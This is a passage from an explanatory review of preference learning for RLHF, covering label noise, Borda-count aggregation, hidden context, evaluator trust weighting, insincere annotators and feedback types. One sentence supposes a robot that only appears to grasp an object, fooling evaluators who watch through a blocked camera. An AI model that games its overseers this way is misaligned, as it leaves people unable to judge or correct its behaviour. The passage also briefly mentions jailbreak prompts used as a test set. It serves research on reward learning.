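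The method scores answers one at a time, whereas HH-RLHF records which of two answers people preferred. An answer can lose because it is bad or because the other one was excellent. Suppose annotators never make mistakes, and each comparison pairs two answers at random. An answer that is better than 60% of the others will win 60% of its comparisons. A classifier that sees this answer alone should predict a win, and it will be wrong 40% of the time. Across answers of every quality, even a perfect judge of single answers would contradict an average of 25% of the labels, although every label is correct. If the two answers in each pair are usually close in quality, the figure approaches 50%.

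Cleanlab flags only labels that contradict a fairly confident prediction, so it would not flag all of these. Still, the results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of the samples in SHP, which also consists of comparisons, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, whose annotators scored each answer separately.

A flag can also be wrong because the classifier misjudged the answer, or because the annotator has a minority taste or noticed a subtle error that the classifier missed. Pan and colleagues say only that flagged samples "potentially contain noisy preferences", but their training method discards a share of the data equal to the estimated noise. The method performed well on three other datasets in which the researchers had flipped up to 20% of the labels themselves and so knew which ones were wrong. That result doesn't show that the flagged labels in HH-RLHF are wrong.

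Zhu and Kang checked every one of their database examples, so they could say that 62% contained errors. The nearest equivalent for preferences would be to have several people judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged comparisons more than once, without seeing the original labels. If they disagreed with the flagged labels no more often than with the unflagged ones, the flags would be better evidence about the classifier than about the annotators.

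## Panels that differ in expertise, values and honesty

Two annotators may disagree because one knows more, because they want different things, or because one is lying. The labels look the same in all three cases. When developers pool the labels, training combines them by a rule that voting theorists have studied since the eighteenth century.

### Sixty people against forty

When 60 evaluators always choose answer A and 40 always choose answer B, the Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's, no matter how strongly either group prefers its answer.

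| Advantage of A for each of the 60 | Advantage of B for each of the 40 | Average advantage of A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 10 | −3.4 | 0.41 |

In the last row A is much the worse answer on average, but a system trained on this reward would still prefer it.

Mistakes can supply some of the missing information, because people who care little about a choice may make it less reliably. If everyone in the last row followed the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, the 60 would choose A only 73% of the time and the 40 would almost never choose it. A would win 44% of comparisons, and the fitted gap would favour B by 0.25, which is in the right direction but far short of 3.4. Even this depends on people choosing inconsistently when they care little, and someone with a mild but clear preference may choose the same option every time.

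Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method can always recover even which answer has the higher average value from comparisons alone. In their proof, answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, answer B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so it averages 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it averages −1. B is better in the first population and A in the second, but half the people choose B in both, so the learner gets identical data.

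### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects evaluators' answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an evaluator's identity or the standard they were applying. They describe a college admissions chatbot that learns from its users, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

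The paper's main theorem is that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count. In a Borda election, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that voter ranks lower. In preference learning, an option's Borda count is the average probability that an evaluator prefers it to another option. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any option any score. It holds because the Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each option's total number of wins. A higher reward means more predicted wins, so options that won more often get higher rewards.

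Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which this rule picks an option with a lower average value, even though most evaluators prefer the one with the higher average.

| Option | Value to evaluators | Average value | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

Option A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. B loses to A but beats C by 90 to 10, so B wins 130 comparisons in total to A's 120 and receives the highest reward. Voting theorists call an option that beats every rival head to head, as A does, a Condorcet winner. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of links between voting theory and machine learning, RLHF inherits a known flaw of the Borda count, which does not always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one.

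The outcome also depends on C, although C loses to both of the others. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and rank first. So adding an answer to the set shown to evaluators can change which of two other answers gets the higher reward. Elections have a fixed list of candidates. But Dai and Fleisig, whose work the survey discusses, point out that a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and that the model changes while developers collect the data.

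Pooling doesn't distort the ranking if people disagree in the same way about every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order matches the order of the averages if evaluators' deviations from the average are independent between options and follow the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Momentary slips of judgment may roughly meet these conditions. The example doesn't meet them, because A divides people sharply and C doesn't divide them at all.

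Developers can also choose a different voting rule. If a model predicts how often people would choose each option over every other, as general-preference methods do, a developer can apply the Copeland rule, which scores each option by the number of rivals it beats by majority minus the number it loses to. This rule would select A here. In the case of the 60 and the 40, it would still select A when B is far better on average, because it counts majorities without measuring strength of preference.

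### Learning a distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers should at least find out where people disagree. In their distributional preference learning, the model gives each answer a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

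where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Another version spreads the probability over ten evenly spaced values. The learner can recognise a contested answer because its success depends little on the quality of its rival. Option A, for example, won 60% of its comparisons with both B and C.

A developer can then score answers by a low percentile instead of the mean. Suppose answer A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and answer B has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Scoring by the mean would favor A, but a cautious system would choose B because its first percentile is about −0.7, compared with about −6 for A.

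The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators compared some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were. In the original data, the reward model could infer the standard from the prompt, since most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time. The experiment therefore tests a conflict that the researchers deliberately strengthened, partly with machine-generated labels.

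They then gave the reward models 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Type of reward model | Training labels | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
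| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring by the first percentile of the learned distribution. Learning the distribution did not help by itself. In the best version, this scoring cut the number of harmful preferences from 47 to 25 and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The version that learned a normal distribution cut the number only from 47 to 38, which could be chance. The researchers measured what the reward models preferred and did not train a chatbot on them.

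The method also detected that the labels mixed two standards. The researchers calculated the share of variation in value that comes from differences between answers rather than disagreement about the same answer. In the version that assumes a normal distribution, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the mixture. A low share can be a reason for a developer to look for hidden context, but it doesn't identify the cause. The proof about the two populations also still applies. Their data are identical, so any spread the method infers depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

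### Deciding whom to ask

If evaluators disagree because some know more than others, a learner can send each question to someone with the relevant expertise. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four evaluators who shared the same goal but specialised in different kinds of robot behaviour. Each evaluator's rationality parameter β was high for pairs of clips within their speciality and low for other pairs. The researchers trained two simple systems with PEBBLE, a widely used preference-learning algorithm, and compared choosing an evaluator at random with choosing the most expert one for each pair. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final score over five runs.

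| Evaluator | Pairs of clips chosen for | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Uncertainty of the reward model | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Uncertainty of the reward model | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The benefit is clear for walking but less certain for the pole, where results varied widely between runs. Pairing similar clips was meant to avoid comparisons that have no expert because each clip falls within a different evaluator's speciality. But the learner gains little from comparing clips that are too similar, which may explain the lower score for the pole.

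The learner in this experiment knew every evaluator's β. A real learner would have to estimate it. Estimating one demonstrator's general skill is already hard, and estimating several people's skill at each kind of question is harder. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts suggested this estimation would be challenging. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a related adjustment to the Bradley-Terry model, based on how closely an annotator's answer is expected to match their true preferences.

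Experts also cost more. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that, at every step, either acts on what it already knows or pays an evaluator to compare two items. In one test, the learner recommends conferences to a doctoral student and can consult professors whose judgment ranges from random (β = 0) to almost perfect (β = 50). A learner that planned several steps ahead did better than learners that asked all their questions in a fixed period, and choosing a specific professor worked better than leaving that choice open. An earlier method, from *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues), plans only one step ahead and picks the evaluator whose next answer should reduce the learner's error most.

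A less reliable evaluator is sometimes more useful than a more reliable one, even at the same price. Suppose the student values theory papers most, then benchmarks, then applications. One conference publishes half theory and half applications, and another publishes only benchmarks. The first is better for the student only if the gap in value between theory and benchmarks is larger than the gap between benchmarks and applications. A professor's answers reveal the size of these gaps only if the professor sometimes errs on close calls and the learner knows how error-prone the professor is.

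### Trusting, ignoring or reversing an evaluator

An evaluator who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as one who always gives the right answer, as long as the learner knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this fact in a method called TriTrust. It learns one reward function for everyone and a trust weight α for each evaluator:

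P(evaluator k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k (R(A) − R(B))))

If an evaluator's weight is positive, the learner treats a vote for B over A as evidence for B. If the weight is near zero, the learner ignores the vote, and if it is negative, the learner treats the vote as evidence for A.

The learner adjusts the reward function and each evaluator's weight together. An evaluator's weight rises if their answers mostly agree with the current reward function, moves towards zero if their answers are unrelated to it, and falls below zero if their answers consistently contradict it. All the weights start equal and every reward starts at zero, so the first update works like a simple majority vote.

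Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on four simulated robot tasks. In three of the tasks, four evaluators each judged different pairs of clips. Three of the evaluators were reliable, and the fourth gave either reversed or random judgments.

With one reversed evaluator, TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. RIME, the error-removing method that Li and colleagues used, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and ordinary PEBBLE stayed near zero. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800 and the best alternative 570. TriTrust also kept a high success rate at opening a door, where PEBBLE's fell sharply. The gaps were smaller when the fourth evaluator was random rather than reversed. The comparison somewhat favours TriTrust, because RIME looks for individual wrong labels without information about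 who gave them.

In the fourth task, walking, the researchers varied the mix of evaluators on a panel of five. With two reliable and three random evaluators, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. Replacing one random evaluator with a reversed one raised the score to 533. A similar replacement helped in three of the four cases they could compare, and the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

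### The same fit with the opposite goal

TriTrust's predictions depend only on the product of the trust weight and the reward difference, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same. Suppose three evaluators choose A 73% of the time and a fourth chooses it 27% of the time. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, weights of 1, 1, 1 and −1 fit these answers perfectly. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's, weights of −1, −1, −1 and 1 fit them just as well, and the three evaluators who agree are all wrong. Collecting more answers cannot show which explanation is right.

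TriTrust learns the preferences of the larger group. In simulations with ten evaluators, it learned the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable evaluators outnumbered reversed ones, did little better than chance when the two groups were the same size, and learned the opposite goal when reversed evaluators were in the majority. Starting with equal rewards is essential. When training started with large random rewards instead, TriTrust learned the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable evaluators and one reversed one.

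A majority can also be honestly mistaken. Suppose three evaluators watch a robot through a camera that its hand can block, and a fourth stands beside the robot. If the robot often only appears to grasp the object, the learner may infer that the fourth evaluator is unreliable and reverse the only correct answers.

Determining which side is right requires something outside the data, such as a trusted evaluator or questions with known answers. Hosseini and colleagues leave such anchors to future work, but a simple calculation suggests that a few could be enough. Suppose a reliable evaluator answers 88% of the known-answer questions correctly and a reversed one 12%. Classifying either evaluator by the majority of their answers to nine questions would be wrong only about one time in 500. If shared comparisons link the evaluators, the sign of one evaluator's weight determines the signs of all the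 others. In the robot experiments, no two evaluators judged the same pair, so only the shared reward model linked them, and the paper's proof doesn't cover that case.

### How far experts agree with each other

Giving experts more weight would settle fewer disagreements if experts differed from one another as much as non-experts do. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) examined this with data Lane and colleagues had collected from a competition to design an arm for Astrobee, a flying NASA robot. In 3,850 evaluations, 374 people scored designs from 1 to 7 for feasibility, novelty and overall quality.

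For each group of evaluators, Kitch and Shah found the rule that best converted the feasibility and novelty scores into the overall score, requiring only that a higher score on either criterion never lowers the overall score. The remaining error, measured as an average squared difference, indicates how inconsistently the group weighs the two criteria.

| Evaluators' expertise | Evaluations | Remaining error (95% interval) | Error on new evaluations (standard error) |
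|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics and aerospace | 89 | 0.41 (0.24–0.60) | 0.53 (0.15) |
| One of the two | 719 | 0.65 (0.54–0.79) | 0.59 (0.09) |
| Neither | 3,042 | 0.85 (0.77–0.92) | 0.86 (0.07) |
| Everyone | 3,850 | 0.85 (0.79–0.92) | 0.89 (0.08) |

Evaluators with expertise in both fields were the most consistent. Kitch and Shah state that the differences in remaining error between the other three rows are not statistically significant, and the intervals for the top two rows overlap slightly.

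The small size of the top group can also make it look more consistent than it is. There are 49 possible combinations of feasibility and novelty scores, so a flexible rule can fit 89 evaluations closely even if they are partly random. The error on new evaluations is better evidence of consistency. It was lower for the experts, even though having less data to learn from should have raised it. But the 89 evaluations may have come from very few people, about nine if each person did the average of about ten. Even if the experts were consistent, they could still be wrong about which designs were good.

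### Insincere answers

Evaluators may also give answers they don't believe. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to be vulnerable to this and that preference learning inherits the weakness. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest and judges every pair once, A wins 160 comparisons and B wins 140, so A gets the higher reward. If the 40 claim that A is worse than C, A wins only 120 and B ranks first. B would still rank first if only 21 of them lied. The dishonest annotators report their true preference for B over A, so checking only that comparison would not expose them.

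Evaluators who want to sabotage the system, not just get their own way, may reverse all their answers. TriTrust's results suggest that a learner can use such answers if it knows who gave them and most of the panel is honest. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated an evaluator who reversed answers only some of the time, the learner gave that evaluator a weight near or slightly above zero and still found the right direction in every run.

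A single trust weight offers less protection against someone who lies only about one subject. Their honest answers on other subjects can earn them a high weight, which then also applies to the subject they lie about. Hosseini and colleagues suggest letting trust vary with context but have not tested this. Known-answer questions can help if they cover each sensitive subject and look like ordinary work, since a dishonest evaluator who recognises them can answer them correctly. A trusted evaluator can also repeat a random sample of each person's comparisons, a check that doesn't need to be disguised.

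Another defence is to make lying unprofitable. The paper on truthful feedback that distinguished reported from real preferences uses a standard method from economics, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. In its usual form, people report how much each outcome is worth to them, and anyone whose report changes the outcome pays for the loss this causes everyone else. If an evaluator's report switches the outcome from A to B and costs the others 5 in total, the evaluator pays 5. Exaggerating to get B therefore benefits the evaluator only if B really is worth over 5 more to them than A, and in that case an honest report would also have produced B. The method requires people to put comparable prices on outcomes, and it can fail if several of them coordinate their lies.

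Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a theorem about incentives, and Hosseini and colleagues got their result from simulated evaluators. Neither group measured how often paid annotators answer insincerely.

### Removing disagreement or keeping it

Kitch and Shah make a good case for removing some disagreement. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference ICLR score each paper for contribution, soundness and presentation, then give an overall rating. Two reviewers who agree on all three scores may still give different ratings because they weigh the criteria differently, so an author's chances depend partly on which reviewers they get. Using a simplified model of the process, Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions for the 2026 conference would change if every reviewer used the weights of the reviewers as a whole. They suggest using these shared weights to flag unusual ratings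 for a person to check.

The case against averaging evaluators' judgments is also strong when a question has a definite answer. If a pharmacist and a layperson disagree about whether a dose is safe, a reward model that averages their answers is less safe than one that follows the pharmacist.

But learners that weigh evaluators by how much they agree with others treat an honest minority like saboteurs. If TriTrust learned only from the 60 people who always choose A and the 40 who always choose B, it would give the 40 negative weights. Their votes for B would then count as votes for A, making 100 for A and none for B, and the reward gap would keep growing for as long as training continued. Ordinary pooling only outvotes the minority, and the gap settles at 0.41. Freedman and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all their evaluators want the same thing, and leave differences in values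 to social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences.

Keeping disagreement also creates problems. A system must give one answer, so someone has to decide how much each group's preferences count. Counting strength of feeling would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting strength of feeling would also reward people for exaggerating. And some disagreement doesn't reflect values, as with the annotator who scored the same greeting at 10, 50 and 100.

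*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that training on simply pooled preferences is not neutral, though defenders might say it treats everyone equally and spares developers these political decisions. Its reason is that every training objective already contains a rule for combining preferences. In standard RLHF, that rule is roughly the Borda count, whether or not the developer chose it.

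Developers can treat different kinds of disagreement differently. An evaluator who is careless, ignorant or openly hostile will do badly on questions with known answers, while one with unusual values should do as well as anyone else. Trust weights based on those questions can therefore screen for competence without penalising minority opinions, which weights based on agreement can't do. For questions of value, developers can train a separate reward model for each group or standard and decide openly how to combine them. They can do this only if they record who gave each label and what that person was asked to judge. The HH-RLHF dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues could measure what happens when a reward model is trained on a mix of the two.

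## Fitting the interface and the type of feedback to the evaluator

Most of the repairs so far change the learner, for example by giving it a more accurate model of the people it learns from. Developers can also change the question, the screen or the evaluators' training so that people's answers fit the formula already in use more closely, as Christiano and colleagues did in a small way with their "tie" and "can't tell" buttons. Or they can ask for a type of feedback that their evaluators are better at giving.

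### Two accounts of what people compare

The Bradley-Terry formula needs one number for each clip. The usual choice is partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. But an evaluator may instead judge how well the system is acting, given where it could still get to. Regret measures this. It is the amount by which the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available:

regret(clip) = Σ ( V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) )

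V\*(s) is the total reward the best possible behaviour would collect from situation s onwards, and Q\*(s, a) is the same total if the first action is a. An optimal clip has a regret of zero.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin it picks up, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Coins disappear once they are picked up. The van starts five moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 45. In one clip it drives three squares in the wrong direction and picks up three coins, and in the other it drives three squares towards the destination.

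| | Collects coins | Heads for the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 3 × (−1 + 1) = 0 | −3 |
| Best reward still available | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible total | 42 | 45 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

With β = 1, an evaluator who judges by partial return picks the coin collector 95% of the time, and one who judges by regret picks it 5% of the time, even though both want the van to score as many points as possible.

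If evaluators judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, it learns that every step towards the destination is rewarding in itself. A system trained on this reward may still drive well, because the best action in each situation gets the highest score. But the reward describes good decisions on one particular map, so if the destination moves, it still favours steps towards the old one.

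Partial return and regret differ further when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 100 one time in a hundred, so buying one loses 1 on average. Someone who buys a ticket and wins has a partial return of 98, and someone who doesn't buy has 0. By regret, the buyer did worse whether or not the ticket won. A third measure, change in expected return, adds the reward collected in the clip to the best reward still available at the end, then subtracts the best reward available at the start. By this measure, good luck counts in the winner's favor. When chance plays no part, the measure equals regret with the sign reversed.

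These distinctions matter for robots, games and other tasks with many steps. In most language model training, the whole answer counts as a single step, so they largely disappear.

### Showing, training and rewording

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether people can learn to answer by a chosen account. They recruited participants online and taught them a game much like the example, with a van, coins, roadblocks, a destination that adds 50 points and sheep that subtract 50. Each person then compared 35 to 50 pairs of clips, mostly three moves long. The learner received only the answers. Since everyone had learned the same scoring rule, the researchers could calculate which clip ranked higher under each account.

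They tried three interventions:

- Showing: the screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it was only a proof of concept.
- Training: people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback. The question then asked directly which path had the higher "score so far" or "biggest possible final score".
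- Rewording: instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the screen asked which path "has better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or "reflects better decision-making" (for regret).

The table's fourth column shows the share of answers that matched the target account, first without the intervention and then with it. The last column shows whether the learned reward produced near-optimal behaviour more often with the intervention. Near-optimal means a score at least 90% of the way from random to perfect play.

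| Intervention | Target account | People who received it | Answers matching the target | Better behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Partial return | 39 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | No |
| | Regret | 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes |
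| | Regret | 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Yes |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Yes |
| Rewording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

People's uninfluenced preferences matched regret better than partial return in all four experiments that compared the two, which agrees with earlier work by Knox and colleagues. Partial return, the most commonly used formula, therefore describes these preferences less accurately than regret does.

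Training people to use partial return changed their answers as intended, but the learned reward produced near-optimal behaviour less often. The pairs of clips seem to be the cause. Suppose the learner adds 2 to the reward for every move. Every three-move clip gains 6, so comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal the mistake. But a move that had a reward of −1 now has a reward of +1, so the van maximises its total reward by never arriving. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can rule this out, and the clips, which consisted mostly of random moves, included too few such pairs. When the researchers added 50 pairs in which one van reached the destination early, labelled using the formula, results improved for every group.

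Training in regret did not carry over to the second game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, but rated the difficulty at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7. They were also less confident in their calculations (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 is very good). A simpler explanation may be that untrained people already followed regret in 73% of their answers, which left less room for training to increase that share.

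The effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In the game with chance, where the van could enter tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage answers based on change in expected return. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it made the answers fit regret significantly better.

In the main experiments, each group fitted its own target account best. If the interventions had merely helped people understand the scoring, the group that understood it best should have fitted both accounts better than the other groups did.

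The statistics deserve some caution. Apart from the experiment that displayed the quantities, each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests treated their several hundred answers as independent. The researchers judged the effect on behaviour by looking at the curves, without a statistical test. They excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, so the results describe people who had understood the task well.

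### Wishes and how people express them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues distinguish a person's reward function, meaning what the person wants, from how the person uses it to choose between two clips. When they train people to answer as a formula predicts, they aim to change only how people choose. They draw this distinction in reply to the concern that such training manufactures the preferences the learner is supposed to discover.

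In the van game, "Which van has more points so far?" and "Which van can still finish with more?" have different correct answers under the same scoring rule. A learning algorithm can infer the rule from answers to either question if it is set up for the one people answered.

But the experiments could not have detected a change in what people want, because the researchers supplied the goal. The closest evidence is a survey that asked participants how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. This suggests that people trained in partial return were often reporting a calculation, not their own view of which path was better. That is harmless if the learner treats their answers as calculations, but the answers don't show that people approve of the clips they chose.

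Practice with feedback requires someone to decide which answers are correct. Outside games, that decision can bring in the developer's values, as it would for a chatbot's replies to moral questions. Developers could avoid this by teaching the method on a game with artificial points and then asking about the real task, as in the spaceship experiment. In that experiment, however, the training shifted people's answers only for partial return.

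If evaluators construct their preferences while answering, asking them "Which do you prefer?" without training also shapes the result, because each evaluator has to decide what the question means. Developers could test whether training creates preferences by training two groups in different accounts of preference and learning a reward from each group with the formula that matches its account. If training changes only how people express what they want, the two rewards should agree.

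### What evaluators believe the system can do

Regret compares a system's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, which the system may never achieve. Suppose a car can take either a short road along a cliff or a long detour. Arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, falling off is worth −100, and the detour is worth 5. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but a car that falls off one time in ten would average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on it and should take the detour. The detour is better for any car that would fall more than about 4.5% of the time.

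An evaluator who sees one clip of each route therefore has to imagine who will be driving. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) adds what the evaluator imagines to the formula, where π stands for the evaluator's belief about how the trained system will behave. The evaluator judges each action by its advantage, Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), which is how much better the action is than what the imagined system would do on average, assuming that this system takes over afterwards. If π is perfect, the formula reduces to regret. These beliefs are about what the system would do next, whereas the evaluators in Lang and colleagues' analysis had to guess what had already happened out of sight.

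Dandekar and colleagues argue that evaluators should ideally have in mind the best system that training can produce from the clips they are judging. This usually differs from both the current system and a perfect one. It would be perfect if evaluators gave unlimited error-free answers and the system were capable of any behaviour, but limited data, clumsy motors or a small neural network make it fall short.

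They also prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If the evaluator misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained system's expected return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. The limit is generous: at γ = 0.99, an error of 1 could cost up to 100. The proof also assumes clips of a single step, error-free answers and a system that obeys all of them.

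The researchers then simulated an agent crossing a small grid with a goal worth 200 and cliffs worth −200. Some agents moved at random part of the time, and the simulated evaluators made assumptions about how often. The table shows the average return after training.

| Random moves the evaluator assumed | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
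| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. However, assuming a flawless agent was never more than 1.1 points behind the best belief. Assuming 10% random moves gave the worst results for the two clumsiest agents, even though it was closer to the truth than assuming a flawless agent. These results support the claim that beliefs matter, but not that a more accurate belief is always better.

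Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their answers. They recruited 259 people and analyzed data from 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving safely, another watched it drift between lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

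People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car did (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the crash gives the more cautious answers about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that people were extremely confident about.

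Besides changing beliefs about the car, the crash video may have reminded people how terrible accidents are and so made them care more about safety. People's written comments on the car's skill were more negative after the crash video, which supports the explanation based on beliefs but doesn't rule out that they also cared more about safety. The study did not train a car on people's answers, so the evidence that wrong beliefs lead to worse behaviour comes from the theorem and the simulated evaluators.

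Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell evaluators about the system's known limitations, such as an unusually wide turning circle. They also suggest collecting feedback throughout training and regularly showing evaluators how the system currently behaves. The second suggestion doesn't quite fit their theory, because the system is much worse early in training than it will become, and evaluators who have just watched it may be too cautious. Telling them what the finished system should be able to do would come closer to the ideal, if the developers' forecast is accurate.

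### What each type of feedback demands

Developers can also change what they ask people to do. Each type of feedback depends on a different ability, so an evaluator who is poor at one type may be good at another.

| Type | What the evaluator does | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | The skill to do it well, unaided |
| Correction | Improves an attempt by the system | The ability to find the fault and a better action from there |
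| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | The ability to tell which is better, even if both are bad |
| Rating | Scores one clip | A standard that stays the same from clip to clip |
| Description | Scores a kind of situation and action | The ability to state in general terms what is good |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared these five types and a sixth, descriptive preferences, in which the evaluator says which of two kinds of situation and action is better. The study used ten simulated environments: six walking or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. All the feedback came from programs. Expert systems supplied the demonstrations and corrections, and the true reward determined the ratings, comparisons and descriptions. For descriptions, an algorithm sorted similar moments of behaviour into 10,000 groups and gave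 the learner each group's average true reward.

Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive types generally did best, although demonstrations worked best for the swimming robot. When the researchers added errors to the feedback for a running robot, descriptions held up better than the other types. Moderate errors sometimes even improved the trained system, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that errors keep the learner from giving too much weight to small differences.

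The success of simulated descriptions is weak evidence that they would work with human evaluators. They gave the learner the reward for thousands of specific combinations of joint positions and movements, whereas a comparison only showed which of two clips of up to 50 steps had the higher total. A person can say that falling over is bad but can't put a number on 10,000 combinations of positions and movements. The experiment also gave the learner 10,000 items of almost every type of feedback, even though a demonstration takes more effort than a click. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be difficult to collect in practice.

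Combining several types of feedback could help if their errors differ. The researchers averaged the rewards learned from all six types. For the running robot, this worked as well as the best single type. For a two-legged walking robot, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Averaging can't remove a mistake that most of the types share, and it dilutes a good type with several bad ones.

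### Ratings and comparisons by real people

Only a comparison of ratings with pairwise choices has much evidence from people behind it here. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method that learns from ratings such as "bad" and "good". It scales each clip's predicted total reward to a number R between 0 and 1, and divides that range into as many sections as there are ratings. With two ratings and a boundary at b, their formula simplifies to

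P("good") = 1 / (1 + exp(−k (R − b)))

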